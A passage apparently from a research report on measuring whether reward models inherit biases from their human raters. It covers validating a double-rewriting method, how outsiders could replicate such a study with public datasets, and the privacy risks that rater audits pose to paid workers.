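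Reber and colleagues tested their double-rewriting method on a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used it in place of a reward model because the length of a review should hardly affect its output. They then selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. Simply comparing the scores of long and short reviews gave a growing estimate of length's effect, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the method measures what changes a score, but the test didn't involve raters.

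### Access and privacy

An outsider could run much of this study with public material. Min and colleagues trained their reward model on a single graphics card, and the code and checkpoints behind *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* are public. The Community Alignment dataset could supply the labels. A sensible first test would compare lists with prose, because the dataset's raters are known to differ on that cue. Dialect could be tested afterward.

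The same outsider couldn't validate the method on a leading company's secret reward model, and even public datasets often lack what the study needs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually contain nothing about workload, breaks or what else the raters had read that day. If pool P worked longer shifts than pool Q, nobody could tell from the labels. *MixDPO* (2026) uses HH-RLHF as a relatively uniform dataset for comparison, partly because it doesn't identify its raters, but those raters may still differ a lot.

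Releasing more information about raters would help researchers but could harm the raters. Most of them are paid workers, and an employer could use an audit to infer their politics or prejudices and drop those whose views it disliked. The inferences would often be wrong, because a few dozen choices are usually too noisy to describe one person. Raters also do not consent to a test of their attitudes just by agreeing to help train a chatbot.

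A company could reduce this risk by running the study internally, with the raters' consent, and publishing only the gaps for large pools. Outside auditors could check the code and choose the test texts without seeing any individual's labels. The auditors would still have to trust the company's account of who was in each pool and what instructions the raters received.
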